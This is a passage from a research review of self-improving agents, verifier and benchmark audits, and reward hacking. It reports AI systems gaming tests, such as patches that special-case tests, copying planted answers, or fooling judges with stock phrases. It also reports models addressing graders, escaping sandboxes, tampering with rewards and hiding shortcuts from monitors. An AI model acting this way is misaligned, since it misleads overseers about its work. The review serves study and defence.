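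An agent that writes its own tests might be able to make these decisions itself. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, tested this with language models writing programs to play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model edited both its program and the tests for it. It received the results of its own tests but not the program's score in a hidden evaluation, where the games differed slightly from normal play, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

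Without an acceptance test, every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, across all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests in every game, yet they lost at Pong by the largest possible margin and scored zero in Seaquest. Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, the program passed nearly all of the agent's tests throughout, while its true score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2.

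Rules about the agent's tests did not reliably help. Guo and colleagues tried two rules separately. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. For four of six models, both rules led to lower scores in Breakout than having no rule. The first rule can fail because a stricter test may still cover the wrong situations.

The researchers then added a sealed acceptance test, in which the old and new programs both play a fixed set of hidden games. If the new program does clearly worse, the test rejects it and restores the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the test accepted its update. The table gives average Breakout scores over three runs, plus or minus half the gap between the best and worst runs.

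| Model | No acceptance test | Sealed test | Same test, but the agent sees the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

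The sealed test raised the average for all six models, and revealing its scores lowered it for five of them. But three runs per setting are too few to estimate the size of these effects, since a single model's best and worst runs differed by as much as 52 points.

Much of the benefit may come from being able to reject an update and restore the old version. In a smaller comparison that gave every setup the same number of proposed updates, four models averaged 7.7 with no acceptance test, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep an update or restore the old version, and 15.4 with the sealed test. The agent's own tests therefore achieved about 80% of the improvement without any outside evidence. But this method is not dependable, because in the larger experiment it did worse than no acceptance test for three of the five models that finished.

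The sealed test can also accept a worse program. In one run, the accepted program raised the score on the test's hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2, but the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit for any acceptance test that uses only evidence the agent can see:

false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the evidence from harmless updates and the evidence from harmful ones. It is the largest gap between a result's probability after a harmless update and its probability after a harmful one. Suppose the agent sees only whether its tests pass, and they pass after 95% of harmless updates and 90% of harmful ones. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. Accepting only the updates that pass reaches this limit, because it rejects 5% of harmless updates and accepts 90% of harmful ones.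 J is 1 minus the sum of the error rates, so by the theorem it can't exceed TV.

The theorem is about the evidence, so it applies equally to updates to weights, prompts and code. Self-written tests can still be useful. If harmful updates nearly always failed the agent's tests and harmless ones nearly always passed, TV would be close to 1 and the limit would hardly matter.

### Undoing a bad update

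Any acceptance test will sometimes let a bad update through, so it matters how easily a developer can undo one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) argues that self-modifying agents need regression tests, held-out evaluation, separate versions and a way to roll back.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) proposes two measurements for deciding when a platform can update an agent without human approval. Verifier strength is the correlation between a verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same verdict. Recoverability covers whether undoing an update needs a new approval, how much of the old behaviour returns, and how many tasks the update affected before it was undone. Under the proposed rule, an update can go live automatically only if the platform has kept the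 old version and the verifier's measured strength is high enough.

Both researchers work for Uniphore, and one of their findings concerns the company's own platform for updating customers' agents. Before fine-tuning a model's weights, the platform relies on a language model to score the variety of the training examples. The score should be lower if most of the examples come from one task. In the standard setup, this judge returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the examples were. Its score did not respond to the imbalance in 9 of the 37 configurations tested, while the scores from two larger models given the same examples did. The platform had counted the judge as working because it always returned a score. A simple way to catch this fault is to delete the information about imbalance and see whether the score changes.

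Wang and Qi also tested whether weaker verifiers lead to worse updates, using airline customer-service tasks. They randomly reversed some of the reference verifier's verdicts and used the weakened verifier to choose among eight prompts. As its strength fell from 1 to 0, the average loss in success rate grew to 6.7 points, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The experiment had little chance of detecting an effect because it had only 20 test tasks and choosing a prompt at random would have lowered the success rate by only 6.9 points.

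The evidence on undoing updates is clearer. When the researchers restored a saved prompt, 95% of tasks had the same outcome as before the update, and two runs of the unchanged agent agreed equally often. The researchers then had a model write a replacement without seeing the old prompt. On another set of tasks, three of these replacements matched the original agent's outcomes 75%, 83% and 90% of the time, compared with 98% for two runs of the original.

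Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the agent has already done. While live, three accepted updates changed the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. About as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure, so most of the effect didn't show in the average score.

A developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can restore them as exactly as an old prompt, and Uniphore's platform does this. But restoring old weights also discards everything else the model has learned since, whereas a developer can delete a single line of a prompt. The rule requires human approval for weight updates on this platform because a learned judge verifies them. Wang and Qi tested only changes to prompts, so their experiments don't show whether the rule suits weight updates.

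### Measuring the improvement

Lu's result on removing the teacher shows that an agent may stop needing a checker before anyone has evidence that it no longer needs one. A trained model therefore still needs held-out evaluation, which not all of the training studies provide. Shalev and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts on a fixed set of tasks and reported its score on the same set. This inflates the success rates for both the trained and untrained reflectors, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Yang and colleagues seem to have chosen among saved versions using the benchmarks on which they report results, and they acknowledge that the choice should use separate tasks. They also completed the full training sequence only once.

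Studies of agents with memories or notes show that apparent gains can easily disappear. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods that turn past web tasks into written lessons. They gave the lesson-writing model the true outcome of each task, so verifier errors could not explain the results. On WebArena, one of the methods, ReasoningBank, raised the success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, and lowered it by 4.5 points when they came in random order. The usual order starts with easier tasks, which may help the agent collect useful lessons before it reaches the hard ones.

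Memory also increased the variation between three identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of WebArena tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. A useless method could therefore look helpful in a single run.

The outcome showed that an attempt had failed, but not why. For example, the lessons often recommended using a programming interface, although the agent could only use a web browser. When Ye and colleagues added details about the environment and the scoring, they recovered 31% of the performance lost with shuffled tasks. A loop that writes lessons therefore requires correct interpretations of outcomes as well as accurate outcomes. Weight training might be less sensitive to one bad interpretation because it averages over many attempts, but Ye and colleagues did not test that.

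Even when notes help, the agent's experience may not be the reason. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026), a larger model proposed notes for a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent and kept those that scored better. One version used records of the agent's failures, and the other did not. Accuracy on 2,997 generated decisions was 70.3% with no notes, 76.8% with notes written without the records and 80.9% with notes written from them. Trying out notes and keeping the best therefore produced about 60% of the improvement. In both versions, the model also had the rules behind the correct decisions, so it did not have to discover them.

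The improvement did not clearly carry over to full conversations, where the agent succeeded 82.9% of the time without notes and 81.6% with the notes written from failures. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 5.9-point loss to a 3.3-point gain.

In a separate experiment on tool use, one lesson passed a strict acceptance test with an estimated gain of 4.9 points, but on new tasks its estimated effect was a loss of 0.3 points. Agents given a note with no advice scored 4.5 points higher than those with the standard setup, although Mitra and Saluja did not correct this result for multiple comparisons. They also judged 146 of the 240 test items defective, which weakens all the tool-use results. Still, the lesson's drop on new tasks shows why the score used to accept an update should not also be used to measure its benefit.

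### Gains without outside scores

Two studies improved agents without training them or giving them benchmark scores or answer keys. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of instructions for an actor that does the task and another for an evaluator that inspects the result. The evaluator uses tools, for example to recalculate the totals in a spreadsheet or read the saved state of an application. The method can revise both sets of instructions over three rounds. It adopts a new evaluator only if a fixed reviewer finds its report on the same attempts better supported, and a new actor only if its own attempt is judged better.

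| Tasks | One attempt (%) | Best rival without scores (%) | Revising actor and evaluator (%) | Search using benchmark scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 22.3 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 42.6 |
| Banking customer service (τ³ Banking) | 35.1 | 45.4 | 49.5 | 56.4 |
| Professional documents (part of GDPval) | 70.8 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 83.6 |

The method beat the best competing methods by 2.3 to 4.1 points. The search in the last column did better still, but it had the unusual advantage of being able to use scores from the test tasks themselves. Part of the gain over a single attempt came from making more attempts. On AutomationBench, using the initial evaluator to choose from six attempts reached 31.2%. Removing the evaluator's active inspections lowered the final score there by 2.7 points, and keeping the evaluator fixed lowered it by 1.6.

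The agent still had outside evidence, because the evaluator could look at the actual files and records. The agent could not change the task's requirements or the rules for accepting updates. Even so, about 22% of the accepted changes to the actor that Lin and colleagues could classify made the output worse. In one task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failed attempt. Such errors had little chance to build up because the instructions reset after every task.

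*Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to writing and general assistance. Its method generates several verifier programs that score responses against written criteria. It tests them on pairs, each containing a response and a copy with one deliberate fault, such as an unsupported claim. It then chooses the verifier with the highest minimum detection rate across fault types. A verifier that detects 75% of every type would beat one that detects 95% of omissions but only 55% of unsupported claims. When the agent drafts a response, the chosen verifier identifies one weakness, the agent revises the draft, and the verifier selects which version to use.

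A language model judge chose the results over the agent's direct answers 59.0% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 57.2% for a 27-billion-parameter one, where 50% would mean no difference. The agents, verifiers and judge all used Qwen models, so shared preferences could account for some of the gain. Tasks that a program could check give better evidence of a real improvement, but it was modest. The smaller model's average score on them rose from 36.1% to 38.5%, and its coding score did not change.

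Most of the gain came from revising the current response, and little from lessons stored for later. On one set of tasks, the full method won 58.3% of comparisons, compared with 56.7% without stored lessons and 50.8% with stored lessons alone. The method also had some outside help, since the deliberate faults gave it pairs in which the better response was known, and its verifiers relied on a 35-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues show that an agent can revise its work well without an answer key, but provide little evidence that it gets steadily better over time.

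### Cheating that spreads without training

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

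Rejecting the cheat helped but did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated anyway. Training with GRPO would make a rejected cheat less likely if other attempts in its group passed, but agents can still learn from a rejected cheat in a shared record how to pass the test. Developers of systems with shared records may therefore need to hide rejected work from other agents as well as label it.

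The habit also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. Clearing the conversation therefore removed most of the effect, but it would not remove a habit stored in the weights.

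The model's weights still affected how easily it copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. The rates therefore do not measure how often cheating would spread in ordinary work.

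## Audits of task suites and checkers

In most of the training experiments, researchers planted or chose the faults. Audits measure how common faults are in the checks that developers already use. An auditor runs a check on solutions whose correctness is known from other evidence and counts the check's mistakes, without training a model. Audits have found errors in every kind of check, including unit tests and formal proofs, but the error rates depend heavily on which solutions the auditor tries.

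### Wrong repairs that pass the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the underlying issues. For each task, the model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which is the change that originally fixed the issue. The model proposed up to three patches, and Rajan ran the most promising ones.

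A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan removed any whose changes matched the reference patch. For the others, a second model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the reference patch. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. One such patch applied the fix only when a particular test was calling the code. Another returned the exact text that the test expected instead of converting the data.

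| Attacker | Hackable tasks (%) | Tasks with a difference on an input the issue describes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The last column is stricter because a patch that differs only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The last row is closest to training, where a policy doesn't see the reference patch. In that setting, 28 of the 91 passing patches matched the reference even though Rajan had asked for wrong ones, so counting every pass as a hack would overstate the problem. The first version of Rajan's audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it included three tasks that the attacker had passed only with the correct fix.

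The 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, so the rates may not hold for the other ten. On R2E-Gym, a set of software tasks built for training, Rajan found between 2 and 4 hackable tasks out of 16.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. Of the audited tasks, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

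OpenAI audited only hard tasks, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the faulty tasks it found alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some reference patches from memory. The company, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to Rajan, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

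### Repairing the tests

Rajan also had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the exploits. The repair loop ran each test on the reference patch and replaced any test that the patch failed. A language model then judged whether each surviving test would block the exploit. The whole run cost $3.60 in model calls.

Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. If used as a reward, these 65 tests would have penalised a correct repair. The ones Rajan examined had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behaviour.

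The judge was also unreliable. Rajan ran four versions of the loop and checked the judge's verdicts by running the tests on the exploits. This check could settle 61 of the "blocks the exploit" verdicts, and 31 of those were right. In the version that didn't run tests on the reference patch first, the judge reported that seven of the eight hackable tasks were repaired, but only one was. The version that did run them repaired two, although most of its tests targeted the wrong exploits because of a file mix-up.

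Repair worked much better once Rajan required every new test to pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one. Rajan applied this rule to 324 wrong patches from a public training set and obtained a working test for 290 of them. However, a test that rejects one wrong patch can still accept another.

Large manual repairs also leave gaps. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found a hack for 23 of them. In one hack, a security option rejected only the two unsafe arguments used in the tests. Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, was harder to hack. Rajan succeeded on 2 of its 62 tasks, and only after reading the checking code.

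### Shortcuts in agent tasks

Earlier command-line suites were easier to hack. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. Three leading models, working without sight of the checking code, looked for ways to pass the tasks without doing them. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A language model decided which passing attempts were hacks, and the researchers found no mistakes when they reviewed 49 of the tasks by hand. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) provides a public set of 331 confirmed hackable tasks, which maintainers can use to find and fix faults.

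The hardening method can remove many of these faults automatically by having one agent attack a checker and another repair it. According to Rajan, this lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate at hacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

In these audits, the researchers told the models to cheat, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models cheated without being asked. The tasks had several steps, such as searching service logs or training a model on a dataset, and each could be solved honestly. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to filter a 50-megabyte log but instead found a hidden file of precomputed answers and copied them. The answers were correct, so a test of the output alone would have missed the shortcut. Thaman detected it from a record of the files the agent had opened.

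On the standard tasks, the share of attempts that used a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve legitimately but left the same shortcuts available, and the shares ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but the rate rose for all 13 models. An agent with a low rate on easy tasks may therefore take more shortcuts as it moves to harder ones.

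DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in only 0.6% of attempts, although it shares its base model with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning from the start and V3 mainly on examples. This suggests reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, but their training also differed in other ways.

Thaman also hardened the environments by hiding files that the agents didn't need, checking intermediate steps, varying intermediate results and parsing answers more strictly. The shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the detection rules cover only known kinds of cheating, so newer models may find shortcuts that the rules miss.

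Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, made detection more certain by planting the shortcut themselves. They put the reference solution and the tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder that the agent could open, and a program logged every access. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks with no warning, in 15.9% when the prompt told it to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when the prompt ruled out solution and test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks with no warning and in 59.8% when told to avoid unintended solutions. It still opened them in 16.3% when the prompt named the folder and told it not to read the contents.

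When agents weren't warned, some of their accesses may not have been attempts to cheat. A note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid the agent to read them. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The rates with a warning are therefore better evidence of cheating. They are also lower bounds, because other kinds of shortcuts don't appear in the log.

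No single benchmark measures a model's general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated in 78% to 100% of tasks on the one whose tests contradict the task description, and in at most 2% on the other. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but cheated least on the benchmark with contradictory tests.

### Equivalent answers that checkers reject

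In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited checkers that compare mathematical answers with a key. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is an error, so the audit needed no human judgement.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted (%) | No verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
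| Text comparison from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2 | 0 |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3 | 12.7 |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9 | 0 |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8 | 0 |

The two Math-Verify rows show two settings of the same software, yet the settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers Xin ran through both. With the default setting, 93% of the errors came from spaces and punctuation, which are much easier to fix than mathematical notation. The second checker was right about every equivalent answer it processed. Its errors were all crashes, which need a different fix.

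As mentioned earlier, that checker also accepts some answers that are off by one, because it allows a relative error of 0.01%. That is an error of 1 for a reference answer of 10,000, but only 0.1 for a reference answer of 1,000. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

Models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so the table doesn't give the error rates a policy would encounter in training. Gupta and Joshi report that, on real responses, rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Of 226,000 responses that one checker rejected, 38.5% were correct.

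### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers avoid the problem of comparing answers, but a valid proof is only as useful as the translation of the problem into Lean. For example, Lean evaluates 2 - 3 as 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translation that overlooks these conventions can make a hard problem easy or impossible.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a program proved that there was a fault for 398 of them. Many problems appear in several versions and can raise several warnings, so neither number gives an error rate. Just over half of the proven faults come from one benchmark, ProverBench, mainly because its files declare unproved statements as axioms,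 which a model could cite instead of writing a proof.

These faults can raise or lower scores. The researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In another benchmark, scores fell when the researchers restored missing conditions whose absence had made problems too easy. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a benchmark with faulty statements can still produce a plausible average score.

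Models have already benefited from such gaps. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, but that version was weaker than the one Erdős intended. A bug in Lean let a command report success without a valid proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

Automatic checks can find misused subtraction, but not a missing condition that only the original wording reveals. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models to find such errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people still had to review them. Training methods that translate answers into Lean before proving them have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that 84.5% of the answers accepted by one such system were correct.

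### Judges that accept empty answers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is therefore about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model.

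Some language-model judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten such responses, including single punctuation marks and stock phrases that introduce a solution. The judges could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted 66.2% of these responses on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 0.7%. Larger judges did not always accept fewer, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9.0%.

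Zhao and colleagues fixed much of this with more training. They took 20,000 model responses, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this data accepted none of the empty responses to the same questions and still agreed closely with human graders. Having a judge reason first or take several votes did not reliably help.

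Protection against known phrases may not extend to new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a search that used judges' output probabilities to find words that would cause false acceptances. It raised the false acceptance rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, though phrases that a policy might realistically add were less effective. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. By one estimate, nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

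In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why judges without an answer key do worse as the model they assess improves. They had 15 models judge one another's work. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, but strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the result looks sound. This is why Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier in the earlier example, caught far fewer wrong answers from Qwen3-32B than from Llama-3.1-8B.

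Judges also reject some correct answers to hard problems, partly because they try to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In 39.1% of these rejections, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. When strong models wrote the answers, filtering them with GPT-4o improved accuracy only slightly more than filtering with the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved it much.

### Why error rates don't predict training

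A hackability rate counts the tasks on which some wrong solution can pass, but the effect on training depends on how often the policy produces one and how many other attempts pass. Suppose a policy writes a particular wrong repair once in 1,000 attempts, and the tests accept it. An audit would count the task as hackable, but a group of 64 attempts has only about a 6% chance of including that repair. If 32 correct attempts in the group also pass, the wrong repair gets an advantage of about +0.97, the same as each correct one. If nothing else passes, it gets +7.94.

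Models that aren't trying to cheat submit far fewer wrong solutions that pass the checker than an attacker can find. On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, Rajan's attacker hacked 8.0% of tasks, but only 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches from leading models were confirmed as wrong. The share of passing solutions judged wrong also depends on the audit's method. TestJack, a separate audit, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using different models, attempts and rules for what counts as wrong.

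Rajan also examined attempts that developers had used for training. SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from 5,016 attempts, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan compared 873 of them with the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result on an input that the issue described. Language models reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong repairs and most of the other differences to be harmless. In a sample from a newer NVIDIA training set, the share judged wrong was 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts, and the samples don't show how the wrong repairs affected the trained models.

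The experiments with planted errors showed that an error rate measured before training also does little to predict which errors the policy will learn to avoid or exploit. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness in judges only when a policy they were training collapsed into short opening phrases. Gupta and Joshi report that one phrase eventually made up 94% of its outputs. By contrast, the policies in Zhang's experiment did not learn to exploit the leaky tests.

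Developers can get more relevant evidence by repeatedly auditing the attempts their own policy is rewarded for. A growing share of wrong solutions among them would show that the policy is learning to exploit the check, which an audit of fixed solutions can't reveal. These audits can be cheap when reference solutions exist. Rajan's audit of 400 rewarded attempts from the NVIDIA set cost $2.51.

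## What developers report from real training runs

Developers of the largest models also audit the attempts they reward, and some have published part of what they found. Their training runs use far more computing power and a wider mix of tasks than the experiments with planted faults, and the faults in their checks arise naturally. But developers usually train a production model once, without training a second copy on better checks for comparison, and they choose which results to publish. Their accounts can show that a problem occurs at this scale, but are much weaker evidence of how often it does.

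### Undoing three days of training

In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, Anthropic staff noticed that the model had begun to address its grader. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had picked up the habit in environments that did mention one. It also kept adding disclaimers to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem with rubrics, which mostly credit a response for including something and rarely penalise it for including too much.

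Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved before it learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the environments to prevent the model from learning them again. It did not publish how often the model wrote such notes or how much reward they earned. Staff could catch these habits because they were visible in the text, so a habit that left no such trace might have survived.

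Anthropic discovered only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat, and from then on it built tools to catch reward hacking. These grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than this system could vet them, partly because a person had to decide every flagged case. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

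During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. This figure includes broken tasks and configuration mistakes, and the company gave no breakdown, so it is not a rate of reward hacking. It also counts environments rather than attempts, so the flagged environments could have made up a small or large share of the training. Some faulty environments went undetected, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

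Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments again that summer, this time for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It added a classifier to detect attempts to escape an environment. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, so the company modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

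### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

The experiments with planted faults mostly measured lost accuracy. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) examines whether a model that learns to cheat in training also starts to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production runs where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, became willing to cooperate with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code when it worked as a coding agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks.

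MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to the wider misbehaviour. The reward is still faulty, so the model may still fail to learn the intended task.

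In 2026, Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments. Models had already cheated in some of them during real training runs, and reviewers had found the others vulnerable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its isolated sandbox and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. The model appeared to behave well when a test had no clear grader, so an ordinary behavioural test could easily have missed the problem.

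Anthropic ran the same security simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much. The earlier version is a useful control, but it had also received less reinforcement learning, so a copy trained for equally long on 80 sound environments would better isolate the effect of cheating. The experiment also used only vulnerable environments, so it does not show how much harm a small share of them would do in a production run. Anthropic suspects that its spring clean-up prevented worse incidents, but it has no production model trained without it for comparison.

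Anthropic also suspected that leftover faults in its environments had contributed to the security incidents. In a later assessment of four of them, it looked for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. For example, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common over a run, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it on a held-out test.

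These findings don't rule out a link between reward hacking and the incidents, because the models also pursued their tasks recklessly. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff. Its investigation should provide a check on what the company chooses to disclose.

Outsiders can't repeat the training experiments exactly because the environments are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the same effect at the UK AI Security Institute and released their code, data and trained models. As the title indicates, they found some of the wider misbehaviour without production environments.

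Samyani and Jozdien (2026) faced the same obstacle in *Beneficial Trait RL* when they tried to reproduce a result from OpenAI. OpenAI had reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on many other tests. It had not released the details of its environments or training data, so Samyani and Jozdien made their own. They reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, but the effects were much weaker in other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. Without OpenAI's data, it is hard to tell whether the original method would have done better.

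### Penalties that hide shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Reading it becomes less useful if training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut, because the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

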